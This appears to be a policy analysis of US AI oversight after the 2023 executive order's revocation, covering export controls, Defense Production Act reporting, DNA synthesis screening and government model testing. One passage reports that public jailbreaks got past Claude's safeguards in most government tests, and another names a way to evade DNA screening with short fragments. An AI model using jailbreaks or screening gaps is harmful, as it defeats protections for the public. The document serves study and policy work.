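In May 2025, BIS issued guidance warning that companies might need a license to supply advanced chips to some cloud providers. The warning applied if a company knew that the provider would use the chips to train models for firms headquartered in China, and that the models would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The guidance was an interpretation of existing controls and did not cover commercial training. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register made some licenses for chip exports to China conditional on the recipient screening its own remote users.

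The House of Representatives tried to close the gap more directly by passing the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026, by 369 votes to 22 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bill would let BIS require licenses for remote access to controlled items where their use could pose "a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. It seems to have been still pending in November, when Chinese companies were trying to reserve overseas computing capacity partly because they feared the bill would gain momentum, according to a Reuters report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026).

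Without waiting for the Senate, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to overseas data centers that they know will supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centers that already supplied such companies have 90 days to obtain a license or risk future export restrictions.

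The license requirement starts at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For 8-bit operations, this is 1.5 × 10^18 operations per second, about one sixty-seventh of the speed in Biden's cluster threshold. At that speed, reaching the interim training-run reporting threshold of 10^26 operations would take more than two years, so the new rule covers customers far too small to have triggered a report.

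The new rule is stronger than Biden's 2024 proposal because it lets BIS refuse a license, but it covers different transactions. It would apply to new chips for a Malaysian-owned data center with large Chinese customers, which the 2024 proposal did not cover. It would not apply to the Shanghai company renting chips in Virginia, because the rule concerns overseas data centers. It also does not create a general duty to report training runs by developers from countries such as France or Japan, as the 2024 proposal would have.

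## Whether the Defense Production Act allowed the reporting duty

The 2024 survey and the proposed quarterly rule both depended on the Defense Production Act (DPA). If the Act did not let the government ask for AI safety tests, a company could have refused to answer and defended its refusal in court. No court ruled on the question. The legal case was fairly good for the survey and weaker for a permanent reporting duty.

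### Titles I and VII

Congress passed the DPA during the Korean War, and three of its seven original titles remain. Title III provides subsidies, loans and purchase commitments. The dispute over the 2023 order depends on the difference between Titles I and VII.

Title I lets the president require a company to fill a government contract before its other contracts. It also lets him "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary for national defense. The Defense Department alone uses the priority power about 300,000 times a year, according to *A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker 2021), a study by a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces. Presidents have hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War.

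Title VII of the DPA contains definitions and various powers, including the screening of foreign investments and, under section 705, the collection of information. Biden's order did not specify which part of the DPA it relied on, but it required "information, reports, or records", the same terms that section 705 uses. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), a memo from the Institute for Law & AI, therefore concluded that section 705 was the main basis for the requirement.

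Section 705 gives the government no power over the release of AI models, though Title I might in theory. Bullock and colleagues describe a scheme in which the government would allocate scarce chips only to developers that met licensing conditions. They consider this an unlikely and unprecedentedly aggressive use of the Act, and Biden did not attempt it.

### How BIS connected AI safety to defense

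Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, titled *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code, lets the president require reports from any person as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion, to the enforcement or the administration" of the Act. Congress added explicit authority for industry studies in 2003. An official must first define the scope and purpose of each inquiry, and the government must make sure that no federal agency already has adequate data.

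The president therefore has wide discretion, but the information must serve the purposes of the Act, which mostly concern "national defense". The Act defines that term broadly to include military and energy production, homeland security, space, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure.

In its Federal Register proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) started from the Act's purpose of ensuring that American industry is prepared to supply what national defense requires, then argued that AI was becoming part of that supply. *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports*, by the law firm Winston & Strawn, notes that BIS gave examples of AI already in military use, such as improving the maneuverability and accuracy of equipment. BIS also said that models had to be safe, reliable, resistant to cyberattacks and hard for adversaries to misuse,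 and called this "imperative for maintaining national defense".

That last step combines two kinds of risk. One is that a model fails unpredictably inside a weapons system, which is a supply problem for the Pentagon. The other is that a model helps a terrorist make a pathogen, which could happen even if the model works well for the Pentagon. To justify questions about the second risk, BIS needed the broader parts of the definition, especially homeland security.

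### The objection that the Act concerns production

Republican officials attacked this use of the DPA within months. In February 2024, the attorneys general of 20 states told the Commerce Department that the DPA allows the government to promote production, not to regulate a new technology. A House subcommittee held a hearing on the order the following month. The transcript, *White House Overreach on AI* (House Oversight Committee, 2024), contains most of the critics' arguments. The subcommittee's chair, Nancy Mace, called the use of the DPA "quite frankly, illegal".

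Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, gave the most detailed argument. He said that the Act is meant to address threats to industry's ability to supply what the country needs for defense, and that there was no such threat because the United States led the world in AI. Even if there had been one, he argued, safety reports would not have increased the production of AI.

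*Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra 2025), a paper for the free-market Mercatus Center, reached a similar conclusion from the statute's text and history. Section 705 ties the president's discretion to administering the Act, which Mehra reads as a means of making critical goods and services available for defense. Past presidents had mostly used the Act for tangible needs, such as minerals, an oil pipeline and ventilators. AI was not in short supply, and Mehra thought the reports were better suited to preparing future regulation than to supporting production.

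The argument about shortages is weak against a power to gather information, because the government studies an industry partly to find out whether its supply is at risk. It can hardly be required to prove a shortage first. Commerce had published an assessment of the American AI sector in 1994. Bullock and colleagues add that section 705 does not require a national emergency, and that a White House body had already listed "Safe and/or secure AI" among technologies potentially significant to national security.

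Mehra is right that the reports had to serve the purposes of the Act. But much of the paper's evidence that they did not serve those purposes comes from the order's opening sections, which it quotes on fraud, bias, lost jobs and the labeling of AI content. Section 4.2 itself covered dangers closer to national defense, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

The paper also concedes that a court would probably let a president require AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. Such an order would have to show a concrete connection to national defense, identify specific threats and tie its measures to tangible defense needs. A president could meet much of this test by justifying the reports more narrowly and dropping some of the questions.

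### Safety tests and permanent reporting

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told the subcommittee that Biden had turned a law meant to encourage production into a way to curtail innovation. Bullock and colleagues reply that safety testing is as much a part of sophisticated manufacturing as machining. They point to a 2018 BIS study of suppliers for the C-17, a military transport plane. More than ten pages of the study cover the companies' spending on physical security and cybersecurity.

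This precedent supports BIS's questions about how AI companies protected their models. It gives less support to questions about safety tests on commercial chatbots, because the Air Force buys the C-17 and has an obvious interest in whether its suppliers are secure. However, the critics overstated how much Biden had restricted developers. Developers only had to report the results of tests they had conducted, but Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told the subcommittee that they had to submit to government-run red teaming.

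The objection to a permanent duty is stronger. Mace said the new powers had no natural end because AI would not go away. Bullock and colleagues, who generally defend the order's legality, acknowledge that reporting on an "ongoing basis" was unusual, because earlier surveys had covered an industry at a single point in time. They also cite George H. W. Bush, who warned when he signed the Act's 1992 renewal that using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime would intrude inappropriately on American businesses. His statement has no legal force, but it shows that the concern predates the order.

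Section 705 partly supports a permanent reporting duty. It lets the president collect information "by regulation" and require companies to keep records, which suggests more than occasional questionnaires. BIS could also have achieved much the same result by repeating the survey every few months. The proposed rule's open-ended question about "other information" on safety would have been harder to defend, because an official must define the scope of an inquiry in advance.

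The 2024 survey avoided most of these problems because it was a questionnaire sent to identified companies, as BIS surveys normally are. Its questions about safety tests were still open to challenge.

### Congress and the Supreme Court

Chilson's last argument was that Biden could not use the DPA to act ahead of Congress, which was considering 28 AI bills. Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, answered that Congress was failing to do its job and that the president had an obligation to deal with an urgent problem. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution also defended the use of the Act as a response to congressional inaction. Inaction may be a good reason to want the policy, but neither inaction nor pending bills change what the 1950 statute authorizes.

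Mehra thought courts might extend the major questions doctrine from agency regulations, where they had traditionally applied it, to presidential orders. Under this doctrine, which the Supreme Court set out in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022, judges hesitate to find that Congress gave the executive branch a power of great economic and political significance unless the statute is clear. The Court has since used the doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, according to Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026). A future president therefore could not assume that the doctrine applies only to agencies.

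But the reporting duty required little work from large developers and was small compared with a national tariff policy. Mehra gives no total cost and relies on the possibility that companies would need expensive compliance systems or release products later. Courts also tend to defer to presidents on national security. Mehra cites *Trump v. Hawaii*, the 2018 ruling in which the Supreme Court upheld restrictions on entry to the United States.

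The Supreme Court's June 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* might have mattered more. It ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so a judge would have decided independently whether safety tests on commercial models fell within section 705. That section's words "in his discretion" would still have given the president some latitude.

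Nobody appears to have sued over the reporting duty. Bullock and colleagues knew of no lawsuit in July 2024, and Mehra was still discussing a hypothetical challenge in January 2025. The revocation then removed the instruction that opponents would have challenged. The lack of a lawsuit is weak evidence that the duty was lawful, since the DPA has produced little litigation outside foreign investment cases. Two years before Biden's order, Baker called the authority in section 705 "strong" but expected controversy if the government used it on AI companies outside the traditional defense industry.

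### What the revocation left in place

The revocation left in force both the DPA and Executive Order 13603, the 2012 order in which Obama delegated DPA powers. For Title I, Obama made the Energy Department responsible for energy, the Department of Health and Human Services for health resources, and Commerce for everything not assigned elsewhere. Commerce also holds the power to collect information under section 705, so a later president could have BIS survey AI developers again without a new law, as long as that section remains in force.

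Trump has changed some DPA delegations since the revocation. In March 2026, he gave the Energy Secretary authority to offer companies financial incentives for energy production, and in September he gave the Interior Secretary similar authority, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). These changes concern spending and don't seem to affect Commerce's power to collect information.

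The Act's expiry date is a more immediate limit. Most of the DPA lapses unless Congress renews it, and by early 2026 Congress had extended it only through September of that year. A stopgap spending law then renewed it, probably only until 11 December. A draft published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) in August included a DPA extension to that date. Trump signed the law on 2 September, and it funds the government until the same date, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Congress does not appear to have passed a longer extension by early December.

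If the Act lapsed, BIS might still be able to send surveys, because under Section 705 the power to collect information continues for two years after the Act ends. But under the U.S. Code, Section 705 is itself subject to the Act's general termination clause, so a company could dispute a survey sent during those two years. A separate law in the U.S. Code, *Data collection authority of President*, gives the president nearly identical powers that don't depend on the Act. Those powers apply only to administering certain chapters of military law, so they would be a less convenient basis for questions about commercial AI.

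### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Hegseth gave the company until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I. This would have been far more coercive than Biden's use of Title VII, because the government would have compelled a company to supply its technology instead of asking for information about it. Republicans had criticized even the reporting duty as overreach.

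In Rozenshtein's view, the 2023 order made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the DPA does not reach AI at all, but it did not show that the government could demand whatever it liked under a different title of the Act. The main argument critics had made against Biden, that the Act was about production and supply, would have been of limited use to Anthropic because Hegseth was seeking supply.

Much depended on what the Pentagon demanded. If it wanted the existing Claude model without Anthropic's contractual restrictions, it could argue that it was only changing the terms of sale. Anthropic could reply that it did not offer an unrestricted Claude to anyone, so this would be a new product. Charlie Bullock, the 2024 memo's lead author, thought neither argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power slightly favored the government.

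A demand to retrain Claude without its safety restrictions would have been harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Commerce's regulations generally let companies reject priority orders for items they do not supply, unless the department directs otherwise. Anthropic might also have argued that forced retraining violated its freedom of speech, a question the courts had not settled.

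## Parts of the order that were finished or survived

Most of the 2023 order assigned work to federal agencies and did not rely on the Defense Production Act. People who thought the revocation changed little were mostly thinking of this work.

### The completed-work argument

The Council on Foreign Relations thought the repeal had little effect because agencies had "essentially completed" the order's tasks before Biden left office. Givens said in The Philadelphia Inquirer that companies and state governments were already drawing on the agencies' reports. She added that the order had built on themes from Trump's first term, which might have given his new administration less reason to discard the work.

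The Conference Board, a business research group, was more cautious, writing that agencies had finished much of the work but were still doing some of it. Americans for Responsible Innovation expected finished standalone projects to survive but thought guidelines, programs and regulations were more vulnerable. A likely reason is that officials have to keep applying guidelines and paying for programs, but don't have to do anything more once a document is published.

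The order's deadlines support the cautious view. For example, Biden told agencies to review the data they held for anything that could help someone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, including by training an AI system on it. They had 180 days from when a council of federal data officers finished writing guidelines. If the council took all its allotted time, the reviews were due on 22 January 2025, two days after the revocation.

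Some tasks had no end date. For example, agencies that regulate critical infrastructure had to assess the risks of AI in their sectors at least once a year. Trump's revocation ended the requirement for future assessments.

### Guidance and reports

NIST's guidance is the clearest example of work finished before the revocation. Biden had asked NIST to add a supplement on generative AI to its AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide to managing the risks of AI systems. NIST published the supplement, and companies could keep using it after January 2025.

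The revocation also left developers free to follow any NIST guidance on red-team testing but removed the instruction that tied this guidance to the reports under section 4.2.

Several of the reports were meant to inform later decisions. The Secretary of Homeland Security had to tell the president which types of AI model might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and recommend ways to regulate or oversee those models. The Commerce Department had to make recommendations on models whose weights anyone can download. An official could complete either task by submitting a report, but someone then had to act on the recommendations, and Trump had no obligation to follow them.

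The work on critical infrastructure had a similar gap. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to add NIST's framework to its safety guidelines for infrastructure operators. White House officials then had 240 days to coordinate steps toward making suitable parts of the guidelines mandatory. On the order's timetable, the 240 days ended in late December 2024, about four weeks before Trump took office. Regulators would still have needed to issue rules before any power company or hospital had a new duty.

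### AISI and the Energy Department's tests

The revocation did not close the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), because Biden's order had not created it. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Commerce Department set up AISI inside NIST under powers the department had held for years. Many people assumed that the order had created AISI because the two were announced at almost the same time. After the revocation, AISI's staff could continue working, including under the 2024 testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

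But AISI had no basis in statute, so the Commerce Department could reorganize or close it. More than 45 organizations, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon, had supported giving it one. AISI had also helped carry out the order's instructions on safety guidelines, and Americans for Responsible Innovation expected the new administration to scrutinize it closely now that those instructions were gone. The department kept AISI and in 2025 renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

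The Energy Department's tools for testing models for weapons risks also had a legal basis outside the order. The order gave the department 270 days to plan the tools and required it to carry out the plan only as far as existing law and its budget allowed. The revocation did not cut the department's funding, because the order had provided no new money.

The revocation did remove the instruction to develop tools that could assess "near-term extrapolations" of what AI systems could do. Biden had wanted these because a test designed for one generation of models may be of little use for the next. The Energy Department could still choose to continue this work. This part of the order never gave the department a right to test a company's model, so it had always needed developers to cooperate.

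The National AI Research Resource pilot gives researchers computing power and data for projects, including some on AI safety. It was more vulnerable to the revocation because the order had created it. Americans for Responsible Innovation expected existing projects to continue, possibly until the pilot's planned end in January 2026, but thought the pilot might not accept new ones.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

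Outside section 4.2, the provision on synthetic DNA was the one whose loss could have mattered most for severe risks. A laboratory can send a genetic sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes two early warnings about this trade. In 2002, scientists in New York showed that they could make infectious poliovirus from synthetic material. In 2006, a reporter for The Guardian used an invented company name to order a short piece of smallpox DNA to a house in London.

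Suppliers can reduce the danger by comparing the sequences customers order with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and by checking who the customers are. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) explain in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that an AI model may help someone design a pathogen, but that person still needs to turn the design into physical material, and researchers regard synthesis as the main point at which a supplier can stop them. By 2024, major suppliers commonly screened their orders, while smaller ones did so inconsistently.

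Biden told the White House science office to write a framework for screening nucleic acid synthesis, and told agencies that fund life-science research to make following it a condition of their grants. The office published the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on 29 April 2024. It presented screening as a way to limit the misuse of biotechnology that uses AI.

From 26 April 2025, a laboratory with federal funding could buy synthetic DNA or RNA only from a supplier that declared it followed the framework, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Customers* (2025). The laboratory could check for this declaration on the supplier's website. The same condition applied to buying benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory.

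A supplier could still refuse to screen, but it would have lost its federally funded customers. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that these customers make up roughly three-quarters of the American customer base. This gave the government considerable influence over suppliers without a law regulating them directly.

Suppliers would at first have screened sequences of at least 200 nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), using any software they chose. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes a stricter second stage planned for 13 October 2026. Suppliers would then have screened sequences as short as 50 nucleotides and looked for sets of short sequences that a customer could assemble into a dangerous one.

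The main weakness was that a laboratory could rely on a supplier's own declaration about its screening, although Biden had asked the Department of Homeland Security to develop stress tests. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) argued that relying on these declarations had allowed "dangerous gaps" and called for outside audits and attempts to trick suppliers into filling suspicious orders.

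### What happened to the DNA condition

When Trump revoked the 2023 order, the condition was still three months from taking effect, so no laboratory could yet have broken it. The revocation ended the president's instruction to the funding agencies. It did not withdraw the framework, though Mehta and Hopkins write that the revocation "called its standing into question".

On 5 May 2025, nine days after the condition was due to start, Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety of biological research. He gave the White House science office 90 days to "revise or replace" the 2024 framework, according to wording that Rutgers University passed on to its researchers. That wording suggests that Trump's staff thought the framework had survived the revocation. He also asked for stronger enforcement and for ways to extend screening to research without federal funding.

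Published accounts disagree about whether laboratories had to follow the old framework in the meantime. Epstein and colleagues write that the May order "countermanded" the funding requirements, whereas *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* treats the framework as remaining in place until the science office revised it. The health department's preparedness office, ASPR, wrote in its *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that the framework "established requirements", in the past tense, and promised an update once a new one was available. A laboratory that read this could reasonably have concluded that nobody was enforcing the requirements.

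The replacement was due in early August 2025, but the White House did not issue it until 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The new policy will be in full force in October 2027, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* It still works through federal research money, but has much stronger checks:

| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
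|---|---|---|
| Start | 26 April 2025, with a stricter stage on 13 October 2026 | In phases, with full force in October 2027 |
| Shortest sequence screened | 200 nucleotides, then 50 | 50 nucleotides |
| Check on suppliers | Suppliers declare that they comply | NIST verifies the screening services that suppliers must use, and tests suppliers |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Rules on their sale | Machines must also refuse jobs that a verified screening service has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use |

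CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* adds that the health department will maintain a public list of approved suppliers, and that these suppliers must keep their screening records for at least eight years. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

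*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), drawing on an article in Science, reports that biosecurity experts welcomed the policy but pointed to several gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that a would-be terrorist could order fragments shorter than 50 nucleotides from several suppliers and join them together. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones, so those already in laboratories could still be misused. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would have enough money to do its part in time.

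The policy also does not cover privately funded buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to close this gap by combining two bipartisan bills, which would also make the rules harder for a later president to undo.

If both timetables had held, laboratories would have had to buy from screened suppliers about two and a half years earlier under Biden's framework than under the full 2026 policy. For sequences between 50 and 200 nucleotides, the difference is about one year. This delay is a loss, but the May order and the missed deadline contributed more to it than the January revocation did. Trump could have ordered the same rewrite with the 2023 order still in force.

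The delay is probably less harmful than it looks from the dates, because the largest suppliers were already screening voluntarily. The framework would have mattered most for smaller suppliers that were not screening, and some of those might have declared compliance without screening well. The new policy is better designed to catch such suppliers, if NIST can do the testing.

### The advisory board and agencies' own use of AI

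Biden also told the Secretary of Homeland Security to create an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. Its members, from companies, universities and government, were to advise the Secretary and infrastructure operators on securing AI systems and responding to incidents. The board could not inspect a model or require a company to do anything.

The order directed the Secretary to set up the board under section 871 of the Homeland Security Act, which lets the Secretary create advisory committees. The revocation therefore removed the instruction but left the Secretary free to keep the board or create another. In January 2025, the department ended the memberships of all its advisory committees. This removed a source of advice for the government but did not relieve any company of a duty.

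The rules for federal agencies' own use of AI had more force. In 2024, the White House budget office issued a memorandum, M-24-10, that restricted how agencies could use AI systems affecting people's rights or safety. The office added guidance on buying AI that October, and agencies published compliance plans. The Council on Foreign Relations considered M-24-10 one of the most important results of the 2023 order. M-24-10 only partly covered military and intelligence agencies, and Biden addressed their use of AI in a separate national security memorandum.

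These rules survived the revocation because the budget office had issued them in its own memoranda. They were still vulnerable, and Americans for Responsible Innovation thought the new administration would dislike their focus on "rights-impacting" AI. In April 2025, the budget office issued the revised versions that Trump had asked for, which kept minimum safeguards for uses of AI it classed as "high-impact". The original and revised memoranda covered how agencies should use AI responsibly but did not require developers to report whether a new model could help someone build a weapon.

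## What companies reported in 2024

The 2024 survey included questions for developers about dangerous abilities in their models, and the Commerce Department later said that companies had answered. None of the answers has become public. Outsiders know about the survey only from a few official statements and from trade associations that objected to parts of the questionnaire.

### What officials said

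Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the survey at a Hoover Institution event at Stanford on 26 January 2024, the day BIS issued it. According to Stanford HAI, a university institute that tracked the order's implementation, she said companies would have to tell Commerce "every time they train a new large language model" and share their safety data "so we can review it". BIS had sent a single questionnaire, although her description sounds like a continuing duty.

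Other early accounts were no more precise. Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), a law firm's summary of the same remarks, said companies would have to report who owned the data fed into their models, but Biden's order required them to report who owned the model weights.

The following Monday, the White House said in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that agencies had completed every task due within 90 days, including using the DPA to "compel" reports from developers. Companies had received the questionnaire only three days earlier, so the White House was probably counting the task as complete once the request was sent. Stanford HAI wanted public evidence beyond the announcement and rated the task "in progress". It noted that Commerce had not said which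 companies had to comply, and it had found no further conclusive evidence by the end of May.

In June, Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, told the Washington AI Network (2024) podcast that the DPA compelled companies to hand over "much more detailed safety testing information" than their voluntary commitments did. He also said they had to do so before releasing their systems, but the order did not tie reports to a release. His statement about detail is plausible, but he was defending his own policy, and outsiders cannot check the claim.

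The most specific statement came in October 2024, when the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) said that developers of the most powerful systems had notified the department of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models, and the large computing clusters they possessed. At least some companies had therefore reported on the main subjects. The press release did not mention how companies protected their model weights, which the order also covered, but they may have reported on that too, since the release described their reports in only one sentence.

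### Clues to the questionnaire

The best public evidence of what BIS asked comes from the industry's lobbyists. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group with nearly 400 member companies, commented on the proposed quarterly rule in October 2024 and suggested changes to the survey. Its letter, SIIA (2024), implies that BIS had asked about:

- scores on a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests of a model's general performance;
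- evaluations of dangerous capabilities;
- pauses in developing or deploying a model;
- the role of outside evaluators in a company's decisions.

SIIA objected to some of the assumptions behind these questions. It said that asking whether a company had the right safeguards was often more appropriate than asking about a pause, and that outside evaluators usually advise on risks but don't decide whether a model is fit for release. It also wanted companies to have more room to explain their answers. If SIIA described the survey accurately, BIS went beyond the order's list by asking how companies made safety decisions, which it could not have learned from red-team results alone.

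Answering apparently took a lot of work. Another trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued in CCIA (2024) that BIS's estimate of 333 hours a year per company for the quarterly rule "vastly underestimates" the time required. SIIA also thought the estimate was too low. Both groups cited industry experience but gave no figure of their own, and both were arguing for less frequent reports.

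The companies' answers may have been hard to compare. SIIA noted that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed on principles for calculating training compute only after BIS issued the survey. Two companies could therefore have trained similar models and reported different compute totals.

Red-team results had the same problem, probably to a greater degree. *AI Companies Will Need to Start Reporting Their Safety Tests*, a January 2024 Associated Press story published by SecurityWeek, reported that companies had committed to categories of safety tests but did not yet have to meet a common standard. One developer might have asked biologists to attempt a task with and without its model, while another might have scored its model on multiple-choice questions. Both could truthfully have reported low biological risk, and BIS would have had trouble telling which model was safer.

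NIST's guidance on red-team testing was supposed to solve this. Buchanan said in June that officials would base their DPA questions on guidance due by the end of July. AISI, which is part of NIST, published *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* in July, but only as an initial public draft, as the technology policy think tank ITIF (2024) noted in its comments on the BIS proposal. AISI released a second draft in mid-January 2025 and was still collecting comments when Trump revoked the order.

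### Who answered, and what happened next

Commerce has not published a list of the companies that received or answered the survey. The law firm Wilson Sonsini referred only to "major AI developers and compute providers". Outsiders also don't know how complete the answers were, or whether BIS sent any back for correction.

It is also unclear who read the replies. Buchanan said that the DPA authority belonged to BIS and that AISI's standards would inform the questions, but he did not say in that exchange whether AISI's technical staff would see the replies. This matters because AISI had hired people who test AI models, while BIS mainly runs export controls and industry studies.

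The survey's most visible result was the proposal for quarterly reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) called the survey a "pilot", which suggests that BIS meant it partly as a trial run. But the proposal in the Federal Register reveals little of what companies had told BIS. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds, which was surprisingly vague for an agency that had already surveyed companies it believed were developing such models. It also cited public research by Epoch AI, which tracks AI models, to support its claim that the minimum threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". BIS may have been protecting confidential answers, or it may have learned less from them than officials implied.

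In the proposal, BIS explained that officials could use the information to judge whether military suppliers could rely on a model, or whether the government needed to invest in countering a dangerous capability. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development* (2024) predicted that the reports would help BIS decide whether to impose further AI licensing controls. No official appears to have said publicly that the 2024 answers led to an investment, a licensing control or a change to any model.

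### Why the record is thin

The main reason is that BIS must keep survey answers confidential, which protects trade secrets and keeps security weaknesses from becoming public. Without this rule, a company might have had to break the law to avoid revealing to thieves how it guarded its model weights.

BIS can still publish combined results, as it has for other industries, but this is harder when they cover only a handful of companies. If just two companies had planned very large training runs, each could have subtracted its own figure from a published total to find the other's. BIS does not appear to have published even a general summary of the AI survey.

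Companies worried that their reports might not stay confidential. CCIA asked BIS to state explicitly that the reports would be exempt from requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public ask for government records. SIIA asked whether they would be. Both groups also objected to sending sensitive information by email. SIIA criticized encrypting an attachment and emailing the password separately. Some companies may have submitted their survey answers this way, though SIIA did not say so in its letter.

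Outside scrutiny has revealed little about the survey. The foundation linked to Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, requested records about the order in November 2023 and sued after Commerce and NIST went nearly two months without replying. Its request predated the survey, so it was unlikely to turn up any of the companies' answers. Neither Commerce's inspector general nor the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, appears to have published a review of the survey.

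In June 2024, Congress had a chance to ask about companies' reports when Representative Jay Obernolte questioned Raimondo at a budget hearing. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024) quotes an exchange about whether the Defense Production Act authorized the reporting duty. Raimondo replied that defense now depends on technologies such as AI, semiconductors and drones, as well as "tanks and missiles". The foundation opposed the duty and published only part of the hearing, so the full record may contain more.

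In December 2024, Buchanan had another chance to explain the value of the reports. The interviewer in *International AI Policy* (2024), a transcript from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, asked him which parts of the order absolutely had to survive a repeal. Buchanan named broad goals, including better infrastructure, safe systems and more technical talent, and predicted "far more continuity than not". His answer does little to show whether the survey had been useful.

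The lack of known results is only weak evidence that the reports were useless. Officials had no power to block a model's release, so if an answer had alarmed them, they would most likely have called the company privately or secretly briefed other agencies, and the public would have seen nothing. An open refusal to answer would have been more visible, because BIS would have needed a court order to enforce a subpoena. Companies therefore probably did not refuse outright, though some may have answered vaguely without anyone outside BIS finding out.

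People who say the revocation ended a valuable flow of information also lack evidence, because there is no public example of a company's answer changing a government decision or making a model safer.

### The voluntary tests

AISI's voluntary work left a much better public record. On 29 August 2024, the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. By late October, AISI had completed its first pre-release test of a new model, according to Commerce.

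AISI and its British counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1. They gave the models questions and practical tasks in biology, cybersecurity, and software and AI development, and compared the results with those of earlier models. For Claude, they also tested the safeguards meant to make it refuse dangerous requests.

AISI found that publicly known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, defeated Claude's built-in safeguards in most of its tests. In a set of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, o1 solved 45 percent, compared with 35 percent for the best earlier model tested, mainly because it did better on cryptography problems. AISI called its findings preliminary because the testers had limited time and resources. It published them only after the companies had released the models.

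These tests were probably more useful than the survey for judging what a new model could do. Government staff could try the model themselves and give the same task to models from different developers, which avoided much of the difficulty of comparing companies' own reports. The results were also newer, since BIS had sent its questionnaire months before either model came out.

### What compulsion could add

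The government was already getting some safety information without using the DPA. By June 2024, fifteen companies had voluntarily committed to measures that included testing their systems before release and publishing reports on them. Buchanan said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly long accounts of their testing with major releases. The survey could add details that companies had left out of those accounts, and results for models they had not released.

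Requiring companies to report mattered more for information they had good reasons to keep private. A developer does not want rivals to know when it will start its next large training run, and publishing the location of a computing cluster or the defenses around its model weights could help an attacker. Some companies might have told BIS these things in confidence if asked. But under a voluntary system, a company with poor security, which officials most needed to hear from, could have declined to answer.

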